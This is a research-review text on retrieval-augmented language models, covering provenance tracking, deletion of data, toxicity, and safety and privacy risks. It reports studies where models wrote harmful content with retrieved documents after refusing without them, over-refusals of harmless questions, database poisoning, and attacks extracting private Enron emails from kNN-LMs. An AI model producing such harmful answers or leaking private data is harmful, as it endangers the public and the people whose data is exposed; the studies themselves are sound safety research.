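Small changes can hide a source even when the structure of the text stays the same. For example, programmers often copy code and rename its variables. To test the effect of such changes, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, took fragments from a collection of 100,000 code samples, replaced some of the repeated words with random strings, and measured how highly different methods ranked each fragment's original sample. A method scores 100 if it always ranks the right sample first and 50 if it always ranks it second.

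The exact-match method from OLMoTrace did better than the researchers' own method on fragments of seven tokens, scoring 26.1 against 10.5. It did much worse on longer fragments, scoring 39.2 against 68.9 at 30 tokens and 44.3 against 89.6 at 60. A short fragment rarely contains a renamed variable, so it usually still matches as a whole. In a longer fragment, every renamed variable interrupts the match, and the pieces in between are often phrases that many programs share.

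Gurioli and colleagues' method first uses an embedding model to pick the 100 samples most similar to the fragment, then compares each one's short character sequences with the fragment's. It counts shared sequences and doesn't need one unbroken match, so renaming a variable has little effect.

Exact matching had some success with fragments of 480 tokens, where its score rose to 67.3. The comparison may slightly favour the new method, because its scores are the same as those in another test that applied the renaming procedure only half the time, while the exact-match scores are for the renamed test. But this is unlikely to explain gaps of 30 to 45 points, because renaming more of the words lowered the new method's average score by only a few points. A more serious limitation is that the researchers used altered copies of existing code instead of code written by a model. A model might add lines,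 reorder them or combine several sources.

The researchers deliberately left out code that a person or model had rewritten more thoroughly. They point out that a fragment of such code may draw on many sources at once, so there is no single right answer. The same must be true of much ordinary prose. If a model has read a thousand articles about rent law and writes a sentence that resembles all of them, even a perfect search could not trace the sentence to one article.

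### Keeping risky text out of the weights

Finding a training document also doesn't give the developer a way to remove it from a finished model. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) proposed avoiding this problem by deciding in advance which text may enter the weights. They trained their model only on text with a low legal risk, such as old books, court decisions and permissively licensed software. They put copyrighted books, news and private records only in the retrieval database, so the developer can delete a text if its owner objects, without retraining the model.

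This restriction makes the model much worse on its own. About 59% of the main model's training text was code and 27% was legal text, so it had seen very little journalism or recent fiction. The researchers compared it with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on higher-risk text. Across eight kinds of text that were largely missing from the training data, average perplexity was 19.0 for SILO alone and 11.3 for Pythia. Adding a database with the kNN-LM method lowered SILO's perplexity to 12.0, which closes about 91% of the gap. Putting retrieved text in the prompt lowered it only to 16.9.

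Results varied more by kind of text than the average suggests. With kNN-LM, SILO beat Pythia on news (8.0 against 12.0), emails (5.9 against 6.9) and clinical notes (6.6 against 13.1), and matched it on code. On the other four kinds of text, it closed between 28% and 75% of the gap with Pythia. It improved least on books, from 19.3 to 17.4, compared with Pythia's 12.6. Emails and clinical notes repeat a lot of wording, which probably suits a method that looks up the next word, though Min and colleagues did not test this explanation.

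The test conditions also favored retrieval. Each kind of text had its own database of up to a billion tokens, built from the same source as the test text. A single database for all subjects might do worse. Retrieval also made the model considerably slower. Still, the results show that a developer can leave a large amount of risky text out of training and recover much of the lost performance by letting the model retrieve that text from a database.

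### A test of opting out

Because SILO uses kNN-LM, the operator can see which stored text raised the probability of each word. In one example, the model had to continue a passage from the sixth Harry Potter novel about a mass prison breakout. The closest entry was a sentence from the fourth novel, which led the model to the correct name, "Azkaban". Min and colleagues suggest that the operator could use such records to credit or pay the owners of the text.

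They also used the Harry Potter series to test deletion. They measured how well the model predicted each of the seven novels with two databases of about a billion tokens, one that included the other six novels and one that included none. Average perplexity was 17.4 without any database, 12.9 with the other six novels and 16.5 with them removed. Removing the novels therefore eliminated about 80% of the benefit of retrieval, and the rest came from the other books in the database.

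The novel that the model had to predict was never in either database. The experiment shows that removing an author's other books makes the model worse at predicting a new one, but it doesn't test whether someone could still extract a book after its deletion. It also shows that related texts can help a model reproduce a text that isn't in the database, so an owner who withdraws one novel but leaves its sequels hasn't removed everything that helps the model reproduce it.

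Min and colleagues say that deleted text is guaranteed not to contribute to any prediction. This is true of the deleted entry if the model's weights were never trained on the text, but the guarantee does not cover a long quotation from it in someone else's review. Permissively licensed text can also contain private information. The researchers did not filter personal information out of the training data, and court decisions, for example, often name the people involved. If one of those people asks for erasure, the developer of SILO has the same problem removing the information from the weights as the developer of any other model.

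### What deletion leaves behind in RETRO

SILO keeps its training text separate from its database, but RETRO draws both from the same collection, so deleting a document from RETRO's database leaves whatever the model learned from it in the weights. However, RETRO was not trained on everything in the database. Borgeaud and colleagues' figures imply a training run of about 200 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 400 billion tokens, less than a quarter of the 1.75 trillion in the database they used for testing. The share of text used in training also varied by source. Wikipedia made up 5% of the training sample, or about 20 billion tokens, but the collection contained only 13 billion tokens of it, so the model trained on a typical article more than once. Books made up 25% of the sample, but the collection contained 3.4 trillion tokens of them, so the model can have trained on only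 about 3% of that text.

Deleting a document could thus remove it almost completely or only superficially. The operator can tell which only by keeping a list of the documents the model trained on. Without this list, it is safest to assume that the model trained on every document in the database.

### Copies, embeddings, caches and logs

A model that never trained on a document may still have access to other traces of it, most likely near-duplicates, which automatic filters can miss. To keep test documents out of RETRO's training data, Borgeaud and colleagues compared the 13-token sequences in each training document with those in each test document. They removed the training document if the overlap was at least 0.8, where 1 means that the two contain exactly the same sequences. If a newspaper article of 3,000 tokens quotes a private letter of 300 tokens in full, the overlap between them is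 only about 0.1, so a filter of this kind would keep the article.

The software may also store the same text more than once. For the version of SILO that puts text in the prompt, Min and colleagues cut documents into blocks of 1,024 tokens and began a new block every 512, so most sentences are in two blocks. In RETRO, each entry contains a chunk and the one that follows it, so a chunk can also be retrieved as the second half of the previous entry. If an operator finds a private sentence and deletes only the entry that the retriever returned, a complete copy may remain. Deleting every entry with that document's identifier avoids this, as long as all entries have identifiers.

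The operator should delete the embeddings along with the text. Nobody can read a diagnosis directly from an embedding's numbers, but someone with the same embedding model could embed a guess, such as a sentence with the person's name and an illness, and check whether it matches a stored embedding. In kNN-LM, each embedding also depends on the preceding words, so if the operator deletes a sentence from the middle of a document, the embeddings for the following sentences still reflect it until the operator recomputes them.

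Many systems also save search results or finished answers to avoid repeating the work. Borgeaud and colleagues, for instance, computed the neighbours for their training data in advance and stored them. Such a cache can still supply a passage after it has been deleted from the database, so the operator has to clear the cache after each deletion.

Removing text from logs and snapshots conflicts directly with the need for an audit trail. The record that lets an outsider reproduce an answer contains the full prompt, including text that someone may later want erased. One compromise is to delete the passage from old records but keep the document's identifier, its hash and the date of deletion. An auditor could then see that the document had been in the prompt and had since been removed, but could no longer replay the answer. Sanitising personal details before they enter the database would avoid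 some of this conflict.

### Models trained to look facts up

Another way to make deletion more complete is to train a model to rely on its database for facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built such a model, called an LMLM, in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Its database stores facts as triplets, such as "Geri Halliwell, famous for, Spice Girls". They trained the model on Wikipedia text with lookup requests marked in it. To look up a fact, the model writes a request with a subject and a relation, and the software supplies the answer.

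The researchers tested deletion with TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious information in which a model must forget one set of facts and keep the rest. The test compares the resulting model with one that never trained on the facts to be forgotten, and a p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference between the two. Deleting the database entries was enough for the LMLM to pass, and its general performance did not fall. A newer design, *Co-LMLM* (2026), also passed. NPO, a competing method that retrains the weights to forget, made the model less useful in other ways.

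A high p-value is weak evidence that two models are the same, since a test can miss a small difference. *Co-LMLM* also reports that the model became much less factually precise when the researchers blocked its lookups. This shows that the model normally relies on the database, but a given fact could still be stored in its weights.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested deletion one fact at a time. They asked the LMLM each question three times, first with the database intact, then after deleting the fact and every entry that gave it under another name, and finally with the fact deleted and retrieval turned off. Any correct answer with retrieval off had to come from the weights or a lucky guess. If the model answered correctly after the deletion but not once retrieval was off, the answer must have come through retrieval, even though the fact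 itself was gone.

Without retrieval, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of 12,228 comparisons, or about 13 times. The number of separate facts was much smaller, because the researchers asked about each one in six ways. With retrieval on, the results depended on what else was in the database. The researchers used the original LMLM database and small ones they had built about countries, politicians and sports.

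| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, with retrieval on |
|---|---|---|
| Original LMLM database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| One plain entry for each fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored only under other names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Extra entries that are similar but have different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Extra entries that are worded differently but have the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

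The last row is worse than it may seem because the model had answered only about a third of these questions correctly before the deletion. Its score afterward was still about two-fifths of its original score. In one case, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The retriever then returned another entry, which gave the city as the seat of government of the "Government of United States", and the model still answered correctly.

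Deletion also caused new errors. When the closest remaining entry gave New York City as the largest city in the United States, the model named New York City as the capital. One likely reason is that the retriever normally ignored entries with a similarity below 0.6, but returned the closest one if none reached that level. Returning nothing instead might have reduced both the wrong answers and the number of deleted facts that came back. Raeesi and Roed kept the retriever's settings fixed, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem those settings caused.

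Some of the surviving answers may also be coincidences. In a small database about sports, "basketball" is the right answer for many players, so the retriever could return an entry about the wrong player and the answer would still be right. This could explain why some answers survived even when each fact had only one plain entry.

The paper proposes either deleting every entry within a certain distance of the target or storing all the names for a fact as links to a single record. The second approach seems safer, because deleting by distance would delete the entry about the seat of government but could also delete the true and harmless one about New York.

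The very low rate without retrieval is encouraging, but it comes from a single model with 382 million parameters, tested on simple facts in English. It shows only that the model did not state the facts when asked. A model that has learned to look everything up may fail to answer without its database even if its weights contain some of the information, and Raeesi and Roed did not try to extract it by further training. An ordinary RAG model, which never learned to depend on a database, would probably do much worse in the third condition. Operators of such systems could run the same three tests before telling people their information has been removed.

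### What German regulators say about erasure

The DSK's guidance treats the database and the language model very differently. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to correct or erase their personal data. The DSK considers this feasible for a retrieval database because the operator can locate and delete individual entries. The operator must also remove the information from the original documents, and can use ordinary procedures for deleting records when their retention period ends.

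The guidance is much less optimistic about the language model. It describes how to apply people's rights to a model's contents as a largely unsolved question, which affects RAG systems because they contain such models. Adding a database doesn't reduce the personal data in the weights or change the fact that a model was trained unlawfully. The DSK does see an advantage in using a smaller model, since a RAG system needs less factual knowledge in its weights and a small model may have memorised less personal data.

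People's rights also extend to personal data in the prompts and the answers, so an operator who deletes a customer's file but keeps prompts that quote it has not erased all of that customer's data. The guidance also warns that a model may combine personal data from the database with personal data from its training, and that the answer may not show this. If a former customer asks a company to erase everything about them, the company can find and delete their file, its embeddings and the saved prompts, but it usually cannot check what the model's developer included in the training data.

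## Harmful answers from harmful and harmless documents

The retriever may return a harmful document whenever a prompt resembles it, until an operator finds and deletes the document. Abusive prompts tend to resemble abusive text. RETRO's developers did not measure how this affects the model's output, but Wang and colleagues did, using their rebuilt version of RETRO.

### Toxic prompts and toxic neighbours

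The test used 10,000 prompts sampled from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 text openings for a model to continue. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective API, an online classifier, scored each continuation between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as toxic. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, so it is higher than the share of all continuations that were toxic.

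The researchers compared a 1.5-billion-parameter RETRO model with a slightly smaller GPT model they had trained on the same text without retrieval.

| Model and database | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Nontoxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, no retrieval | 37% | 74% | 27% |
| RETRO, pretraining text | 40% | 76% | 30% |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | 35% | 73% | 25% |

Retrieval from the pretraining text made toxic output slightly more common, while retrieval from Wikipedia made it slightly less common. This fits the average toxicity scores of the retrieved neighbours, which were 0.177 for the pretraining text and 0.132 for Wikipedia, compared with 0.146 for RETRO's own output.

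The prompt affected toxicity much more than the database did. Changing the database moved the toxicity probability by five points, but in every row the probability was at least 46 points higher for toxic prompts than for nontoxic ones.

Wang and colleagues also say that retrieval from the pretraining text raised toxicity more for toxic prompts, presumably because these retrieve more toxic neighbours. The evidence for this is weak. The average score of the worst continuation rose by 0.02 for toxic prompts and 0.01 for nontoxic ones, but the toxicity probability rose by two points for toxic prompts and three for nontoxic ones.

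### Why filtering the neighbours barely helped

To reduce toxic output, Wang and colleagues retrieved ten neighbours and passed only the two with the lowest toxicity scores to the model. The toxicity probability fell from 40% to 39% with the pretraining text as the database, and stayed at 35% with Wikipedia.

They suggest that neighbours further down the list have less in common with the prompt, so RETRO's cross-attention gives them little weight. The filter would then replace a relevant toxic passage with a harmless one that has little influence on the output, and the model would continue the text mostly from its own parameters. They did not test this explanation, though they could have compared the cross-attention weights with and without the filter.

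The filter could also have helped only a little. The GPT model scored 37% without any neighbours, so removing all the toxicity that retrieval had added would have lowered RETRO's score by only about three points. The filter lowered it by one point, which could be due to chance with 10,000 prompts. Most of the toxic output apparently came from what the models had learned in training, which no filter on the neighbours can remove.

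### Dangerous questions and a clean database

RealToxicityPrompts mostly tests for abusive language in short continuations, so the Wikipedia result doesn't show that a clean database is enough to make a system safe. People are often more worried about a chatbot that gives criminals useful advice. Developers try to prevent this with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

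In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether these refusals still work in a RAG system. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, in 16 categories including malware, fraud and misinformation. Each model answered each question once from its own knowledge and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to use only those. BM25, the word-matching retriever, chose the paragraphs from a collection of about 20 million. The classifier Llama Guard 2 then labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

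Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers much more often with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe answers in seven of the 16 categories without retrieval and in all 16 with it.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so An and colleagues also checked the paragraphs. They counted a paragraph as unsafe only if Llama Guard 2 and a second model both flagged it, and then removed false alarms by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets of five included an unsafe paragraph. The table shows how often six of the models gave unsafe answers in each case.

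| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents greatly increased the risk of an unsafe answer, but they were so rare that about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when all the retrieved documents were safe. Replacing every unsafe document with a safe one might have reduced the model's rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to about 8%.

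The last two columns are hard to compare because they come from different questions. Most of the unsafe paragraphs were about malware, and the models may have been more willing to answer malware questions anyway, so the table doesn't show exactly how much harm an unsafe paragraph adds. The first two columns are a better comparison, since most of their questions are the same.

### How a harmless document can lead to a harmful answer

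An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved documents were safe. In some, the model repurposed information from the documents. In others, it added harmful information it had learned in training, although the prompt had told it to use only the documents.

In one example, a user asked for a guide to escaping the police in a car chase. The retriever returned paragraphs on the history of car chases, a legal debate about shooting at moving cars, a fugitive bank robber and a Second World War fighter plane. None explained how to escape. Llama-3-8B refused the request when it had no retrieved text, but with these paragraphs it wrote the guide. One paragraph mentioned GPS trackers that police use to follow suspects, and the model recommended them as a way to avoid pursuit. Most of its other advice did not appear in any of the paragraphs.

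The guide would not have been much use to a criminal, because a police tracker doesn't help the person being tracked and the model also advised the driver to surrender and find a lawyer. The model clearly failed to refuse, but the example also shows that an answer can count as unsafe without being very dangerous.

In another example, a user asked for a political speech that would mislead the public about an issue such as climate change. The retrieved paragraphs included a summary of a book that explains climate change denial and argues against it. The model used this material to write a speech promoting denial. Removing such documents would be a bad solution because it would also deprive teachers and journalists of a good explanation of how denial works.

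An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over to RAG because it mostly covers direct questions, whereas RAG requires the model to combine information from several documents. The model may treat the harmful question as an ordinary summarising task. Once it starts answering, it also draws on its own knowledge to be more helpful.

Some of their other results fit this explanation. Even one document noticeably changed the models' behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse. The rates were also nearly the same when the prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge as well as the documents. Still, the researchers inferred the two patterns from reading answers and did not examine what happened inside the models. Context ablation would better test whether a particular paragraph contributed to the harmful advice.

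A model's behaviour on harmless questions was a poor predictor of its behaviour on harmful ones. An and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B ordinary factual questions and told it to use only the documents provided. It answered 65.2% correctly when the paragraphs contained the answer but only 0.3% when they were random, so it had followed the instruction almost perfectly. Yet in the car chase example, the same model wrote most of its guide from its own knowledge.

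Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, because retrieval didn't make it less safe overall. But it was also bad at using documents. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, it answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, while every other model answered at least 63% correctly and refused fewer than 5%. Some of its apparent safety probably came from failing to find the relevant text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of the 11 models on these questions and rarely gave unsafe answers, so a model doesn't have to be bad at using documents to be safe.

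These models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages probably don't describe current ones. The definition of harm is also broad, and includes unauthorised legal advice and tailored financial advice, which An and colleagues acknowledge may be acceptable in some settings. For example, a legal assistant with a database of statutes is supposed to answer legal questions.

Tests without retrieval can also overstate a risk. An and colleagues used two automated methods to create prompts that defeat a model's safety training. Most of the prompts that worked on Llama-3-8B without retrieval failed when the model also received retrieved documents. A developer who tests only the bare model could prepare for attacks that fail with retrieval and miss plain questions that draw harmful answers only with retrieval.

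### Four versions of the same question

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the effects of the documents more carefully. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, on subjects such as explosives, fraud and self-harm. Their main test has 346 questions, each with four conditions:

- no documents
- the article that contains the answer
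- documents on the same subject that do not contain the answer
- random documents on harmless subjects

The researchers supplied the documents directly, so a model couldn't look safe just because a poor retriever missed the dangerous article. Because every question appears in all four conditions, the comparison also avoids the problem with the malware questions in the earlier study.

They tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Phi-4-14B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Claude Opus 4.7 scored each answer for accuracy and harmfulness, and agreed with human annotators on 95 to 96% of a sample of 100. An accurate answer contains at least part of the specific information in the reference answer, so a high accuracy score means the model gave out what the user asked for.

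| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. All five models gave harmful answers most often when they had the document containing the answer, and least often when they had random documents. With related documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi gave harmful answers slightly more often, though still very rarely, and Qwen gave them much more often.

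Related documents raised Qwen's accuracy only from 15.9% to 17.3%, so most of the additional harmful answers probably did not contain the specific information in the reference answer. In one case, the model refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. With related documents, it answered that they did not contain the details, then offered general guidance from its own knowledge, which may have been vague or wrong. An and colleagues had described this release of parametric knowledge.

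When the document contained the answer, every model's harmfulness was lower than its accuracy. The classifiers did not flag some answers that gave the requested information as part of a historical description or concerned nonviolent crimes. Other answers included a warning that the information was only for education. Ministral gave such a warning before describing techniques for spreading misinformation. Indira Saravanan and Fraser think the classifiers should probably have flagged many of the historical and nonviolent cases.

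When the document contained the answer, models that were more accurate on harmless questions tended to be less accurate on harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70). The researchers had expected models that use documents well to give out more harmful information. With only five models, the correlation could easily be chance.

The benchmark only partly reflects real use. The questions were written to match particular articles, so a document containing the answer is a much better match than a retriever would usually find. The number of documents also varied, with one in the condition where the document contained the answer and usually three in the related and random conditions. All five models are fairly small, and the researchers left out commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service.

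The document with the answer could also be the result of database poisoning, in which someone deliberately adds false or harmful text for the retriever to find. A curated database gives much less protection against this if its owner automatically imports customer emails or public web pages. Sensible precautions are to restrict who can add documents and to review outside material before indexing it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) points out that filtering text before the model uses it reduces such risks only partly.

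### Refusals that come from missing information

A model can refuse because a request is dangerous or because it can't find the answer. A safety test may count both as successes, although the second kind of refusal gives little protection.

In one example from Indira Saravanan and Fraser, the user asked about a particular text's method of causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, Phi-4 declined because the request was harmful. With random documents about gardening, it replied that they did not mention the subject. Both answers are safe, but the reason given in the second would no longer apply if someone added the relevant text to the database.

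The models refused for lack of information more often when given related documents, and even more often when given random ones. This partly explains why they behaved most safely with random documents. The prompt told the models to use only the documents, so a model that followed this instruction had nothing harmful to repeat. A system that also lets the model use its own knowledge might not be as safe.

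Counting refusals automatically is difficult too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted them by reason and agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the annotators thought the tested model hadn't refused, because it first said that it lacked the information but then answered anyway. Software that checks only the opening words would count these answers as refusals.

### How far to trust the safety judges

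The three classifiers often disagreed about what was harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured the classifiers' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma.

The classifiers' results depended heavily on the subject. On questions about fraud, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of answers and WildGuard 16.2%, but ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2%, probably because it checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit text, and fraud doesn't fit neatly into any of these. When ShieldGemma doesn't flag an answer about fraud, the majority rule counts the answer as harmful only if both other classifiers flag it. On radiological weapons, ShieldGemma flagged the most answers of the three.

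Despite this, the classifiers showed similar trends across the four conditions. The ranking of the conditions is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

An and colleagues relied mainly on one classifier, which agreed with another safety judge 85% of the time. The 15% disagreement is larger than the rise of about nine percentage points in Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers. The classifier's errors would mostly cancel out if they were the same with and without retrieval, but they may have differed, because retrieval produces more long answers, and a long answer about crime is harder to judge than a short refusal. Some of the increase could be false alarms, though the classifier could also have missed harmful answers. Judge error is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because in some examples a model that had refused without retrieval wrote the guide the user wanted with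 it.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that a model that refuses harmful questions on its own may answer them in a RAG system, and that the danger is greatest when the retrieved text contains the harmful answer. In both, a model's safety without retrieval predicted its safety with retrieval fairly well but did not guarantee it. In the newer study, Phi-4 was the safest of the five models both with and without retrieval, but Qwen went from third safest without documents to least safe when it had the document with the answer.

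The two studies' findings differ on how often harmless documents lead to harmful answers. In the earlier study, nine of 11 models gave unsafe answers more often with safe documents than with none, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's increase was tiny. In the newer study, only Qwen clearly became more harmful when given related documents.

Newer models may explain part of this, but probably not all of it. Llama-3-8B became much less safe when given harmless documents, while the closely related Llama-3.1-8B did not. The questions also differed. An and colleagues included requests to write something, such as a misleading speech, which don't require specific facts. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded most of these requests and asked for information from specific articles. A related document that doesn't contain the answer may be enough for a speech but of little use for a technical question.

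The newer study's stricter checking of documents could also matter. The researchers kept only questions for which a language model found no part of the answer in the related documents. The earlier study checked whether the documents contained unsafe answers, so some documents that passed as safe may still have been useful for a harmful purpose.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) supports the earlier study on one point, since even one retrieved document made agents less safe. Making the retriever more accurate did not restore their safety. The paper attributes the decline mainly to retrieval itself, not to the amount of text. But random documents made every model in *RAG-Safety-Bench* safer, so retrieval does not always reduce safety. The subject of the documents and the instructions about using them also matter.

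Agents that store records of their own work can have a similar problem. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which an agent switched from a safe response to an unsafe one after retrieving a harmless record of a past task. A procedure for lighting something may be safe in one task but dangerous in someone's home. The researchers attribute this to the records' focus on carrying out actions, which can override the agent's caution in a sensitive situation.

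### Training models to stay safe while searching

If safety training fails because it doesn't include retrieved text, training with retrieval should help. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on search agents, which write their own queries and may search several times before answering. The agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search. After training that rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions, the rate was up to three times as high.

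Agents that searched gave more harmful answers than those that didn't, especially when a query was unsafe. This is only a correlation, because the most dangerous questions may also be the most likely to lead to an unsafe query. But it suggested that the queries matter, and that training should score the agent's searches as well as its final answer.

The SafeSearch method mixes ordinary questions with harmful ones during reinforcement learning. The model gets a reward for answering an ordinary question correctly. On a harmful question, it gets a penalty for an unsafe answer and 1 to 4 points for a safe one, depending on how helpful the answer is. A flat refusal therefore scores lower than an answer that explains the law or suggests a safe alternative. The model also gains or loses points depending on whether each search query is safe.

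With a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced harmful outputs by more than 90% across three sets of harmful requests. The model answered ordinary questions about as accurately as one trained only for accuracy. This is good evidence that safety training can work with retrieval if retrieval is part of the training. However, Zhan and colleagues trained only models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a language model appears to have rated safety for both the training rewards and the final scores. The trained model may partly have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly, so a test with a different judge would be more convincing.

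### Checking questions and answers with a separate model

Many operators add a guardrail, a separate model that checks the user's question or the finished answer and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Operators can change the guardrail without retraining the main model. But a guardrail is often a language model itself, and retrieved documents can also affect what it blocks.

One study tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful questions, first with each question alone and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs added. The paragraphs changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, with rates from 3% to 24% across guardrails. In 72% of these changes, the guardrail had been right without the paragraphs and was wrong with them.

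They then tested the guardrails on about 54,000 answers from eight models. Adding the documents changed 8.4% of verdicts. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% made the verdict worse. The guardrail that was best at checking questions was not necessarily best at checking answers, so an operator should test a guardrail on the job it will do.

One document caused most of the effect, and adding more made little difference. Random documents usually disturbed the guardrails a little less than relevant ones when the guardrails were checking answers, but not always when they were checking questions. Giving the guardrails more time to reason and using a prompt that took the added context into account each brought only marginal improvements.

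A simple precaution is to send the guardrail the user's question and the model's answer without the retrieved documents, so that the documents can't change its verdict. An and colleagues used their safety judge this way, so this problem can't explain their results. The guardrail may still make other mistakes. The operator can use a separate filter to check the documents.

Filtering documents might work better against dangerous instructions than it did against toxic language in RETRO. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, replacing the document that contained the answer with related documents greatly reduced harmful answers in most models. But that comparison assumes a perfect filter, one that recognises every document that could answer a harmful question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend combining document filters with checks on the question and answer, but they tested the models without any of these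 defences.

### Harmless questions with alarming documents

Models can also be made too cautious. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines cases in which a model refuses a harmless question because a retrieved document contains harmful text. Its test set pairs harmless and harmful questions with different mixtures of harmless and harmful passages, in fields such as medicine, law and chemistry.

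Suppose a pharmacist asks how to store a chemical safely, and the retriever returns a safety leaflet and a report about someone who used the chemical as a poison. A useful system would answer from the leaflet. A model that has learned to refuse whenever its documents mention poisoning would be safer by some measures but useless to the pharmacist. Testing with ordinary trivia questions would not reveal this problem, because the documents retrieved for them rarely contain anything alarming. Before adopting a defence, an operator should test it on legitimate questions that retrieve disturbing text, and count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

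## Leakage of private text from the database

An accurate, useful document can still cause harm if the wrong person reads it. A clinic's AI assistant may need a patient's notes to answer that patient's doctor, but it shouldn't repeat them to anyone else. Private text can end up in an answer because the model copied it from a retrieved passage or because it memorised the text in training. Deleting the passage from the database prevents the copying, but the model can still repeat what it memorised.

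The answer alone doesn't show whether a leaked email came from the database or the training data, especially if it was in both. Researchers therefore control what goes into each and compare the results.

### Enron emails in a kNN-LM

Huang and colleagues studied leakage from kNN-LM, which mixes the model's own predictions with the words that followed similar stored text. Their private data was about 500,000 emails by employees of the Enron Corporation. They used GPT-2 as a public model and made a private model by training a copy of it further on the emails. The simulated attacker could have the system complete a text and could see the probability it assigned to a given text, but had no access to the weights.

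The researchers kept the attacker's 1,000 most promising outputs and counted the real phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses in them. In a separate attack, they kept 5,000 outputs and counted those that closely resembled a whole private text.

| System | Perplexity on emails | Personal identifiers leaked | Texts reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Private model alone | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
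| Public model with private database | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Private model with private database | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

The public model with a private database keeps personal material out of its weights, as RETRO's developers had suggested. It predicted the emails better than the private model did, but also leaked more identifiers.

Huang and colleagues conclude that kNN-LMs leak more than ordinary models trained on the same private data. The reconstruction results only partly support this, because the public model with a private database reproduced fewer whole texts than the private model alone (591 against 620). The gap between 28 and 35 identifiers is also small enough that a different set of prompts might change it. The results show more clearly that emails in a database can leak even if the model never trained on them, and that leakage is greatest when the emails are in both the database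 and the training data.

The system's settings also affected leakage. Giving retrieval more weight in the final prediction improved accuracy but leaked more identifiers. Using more neighbours improved accuracy and leaked fewer identifiers, probably because this kept a small group of emails from dominating the prediction.

### Removing identifiers from the emails

Huang and colleagues then tried sanitising the emails by replacing each identifier with an end-of-text marker, a fixed dummy such as "123-456-789", or a random public identifier of the same type. When they sanitised both the database and the emails used to train the model, no identifiers leaked. Random public identifiers worked best, with a perplexity of 16.38 compared with 16.12 for the original emails.

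Sanitising the database was not enough to prevent leaks if the model had trained on the original emails. A kNN-LM normally uses one model to embed the stored text, embed the user's text and make its own predictions, but Huang and colleagues tried using two. When a model trained on sanitised emails handled the user's text and one trained on the originals embedded the database, at most one identifier leaked, and perplexity was between 16.24 and 16.29. When they swapped the two models, 16 to 23 identifiers leaked. They attribute these leaks, which no change to the database can prevent, to the model's own predictions.

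The zeros may leave out some leaks, because the researchers searched only for identifiers in a standard format, both when cleaning the text and when counting what leaked. Both searches would probably miss an email address written as "jane at company dot com".

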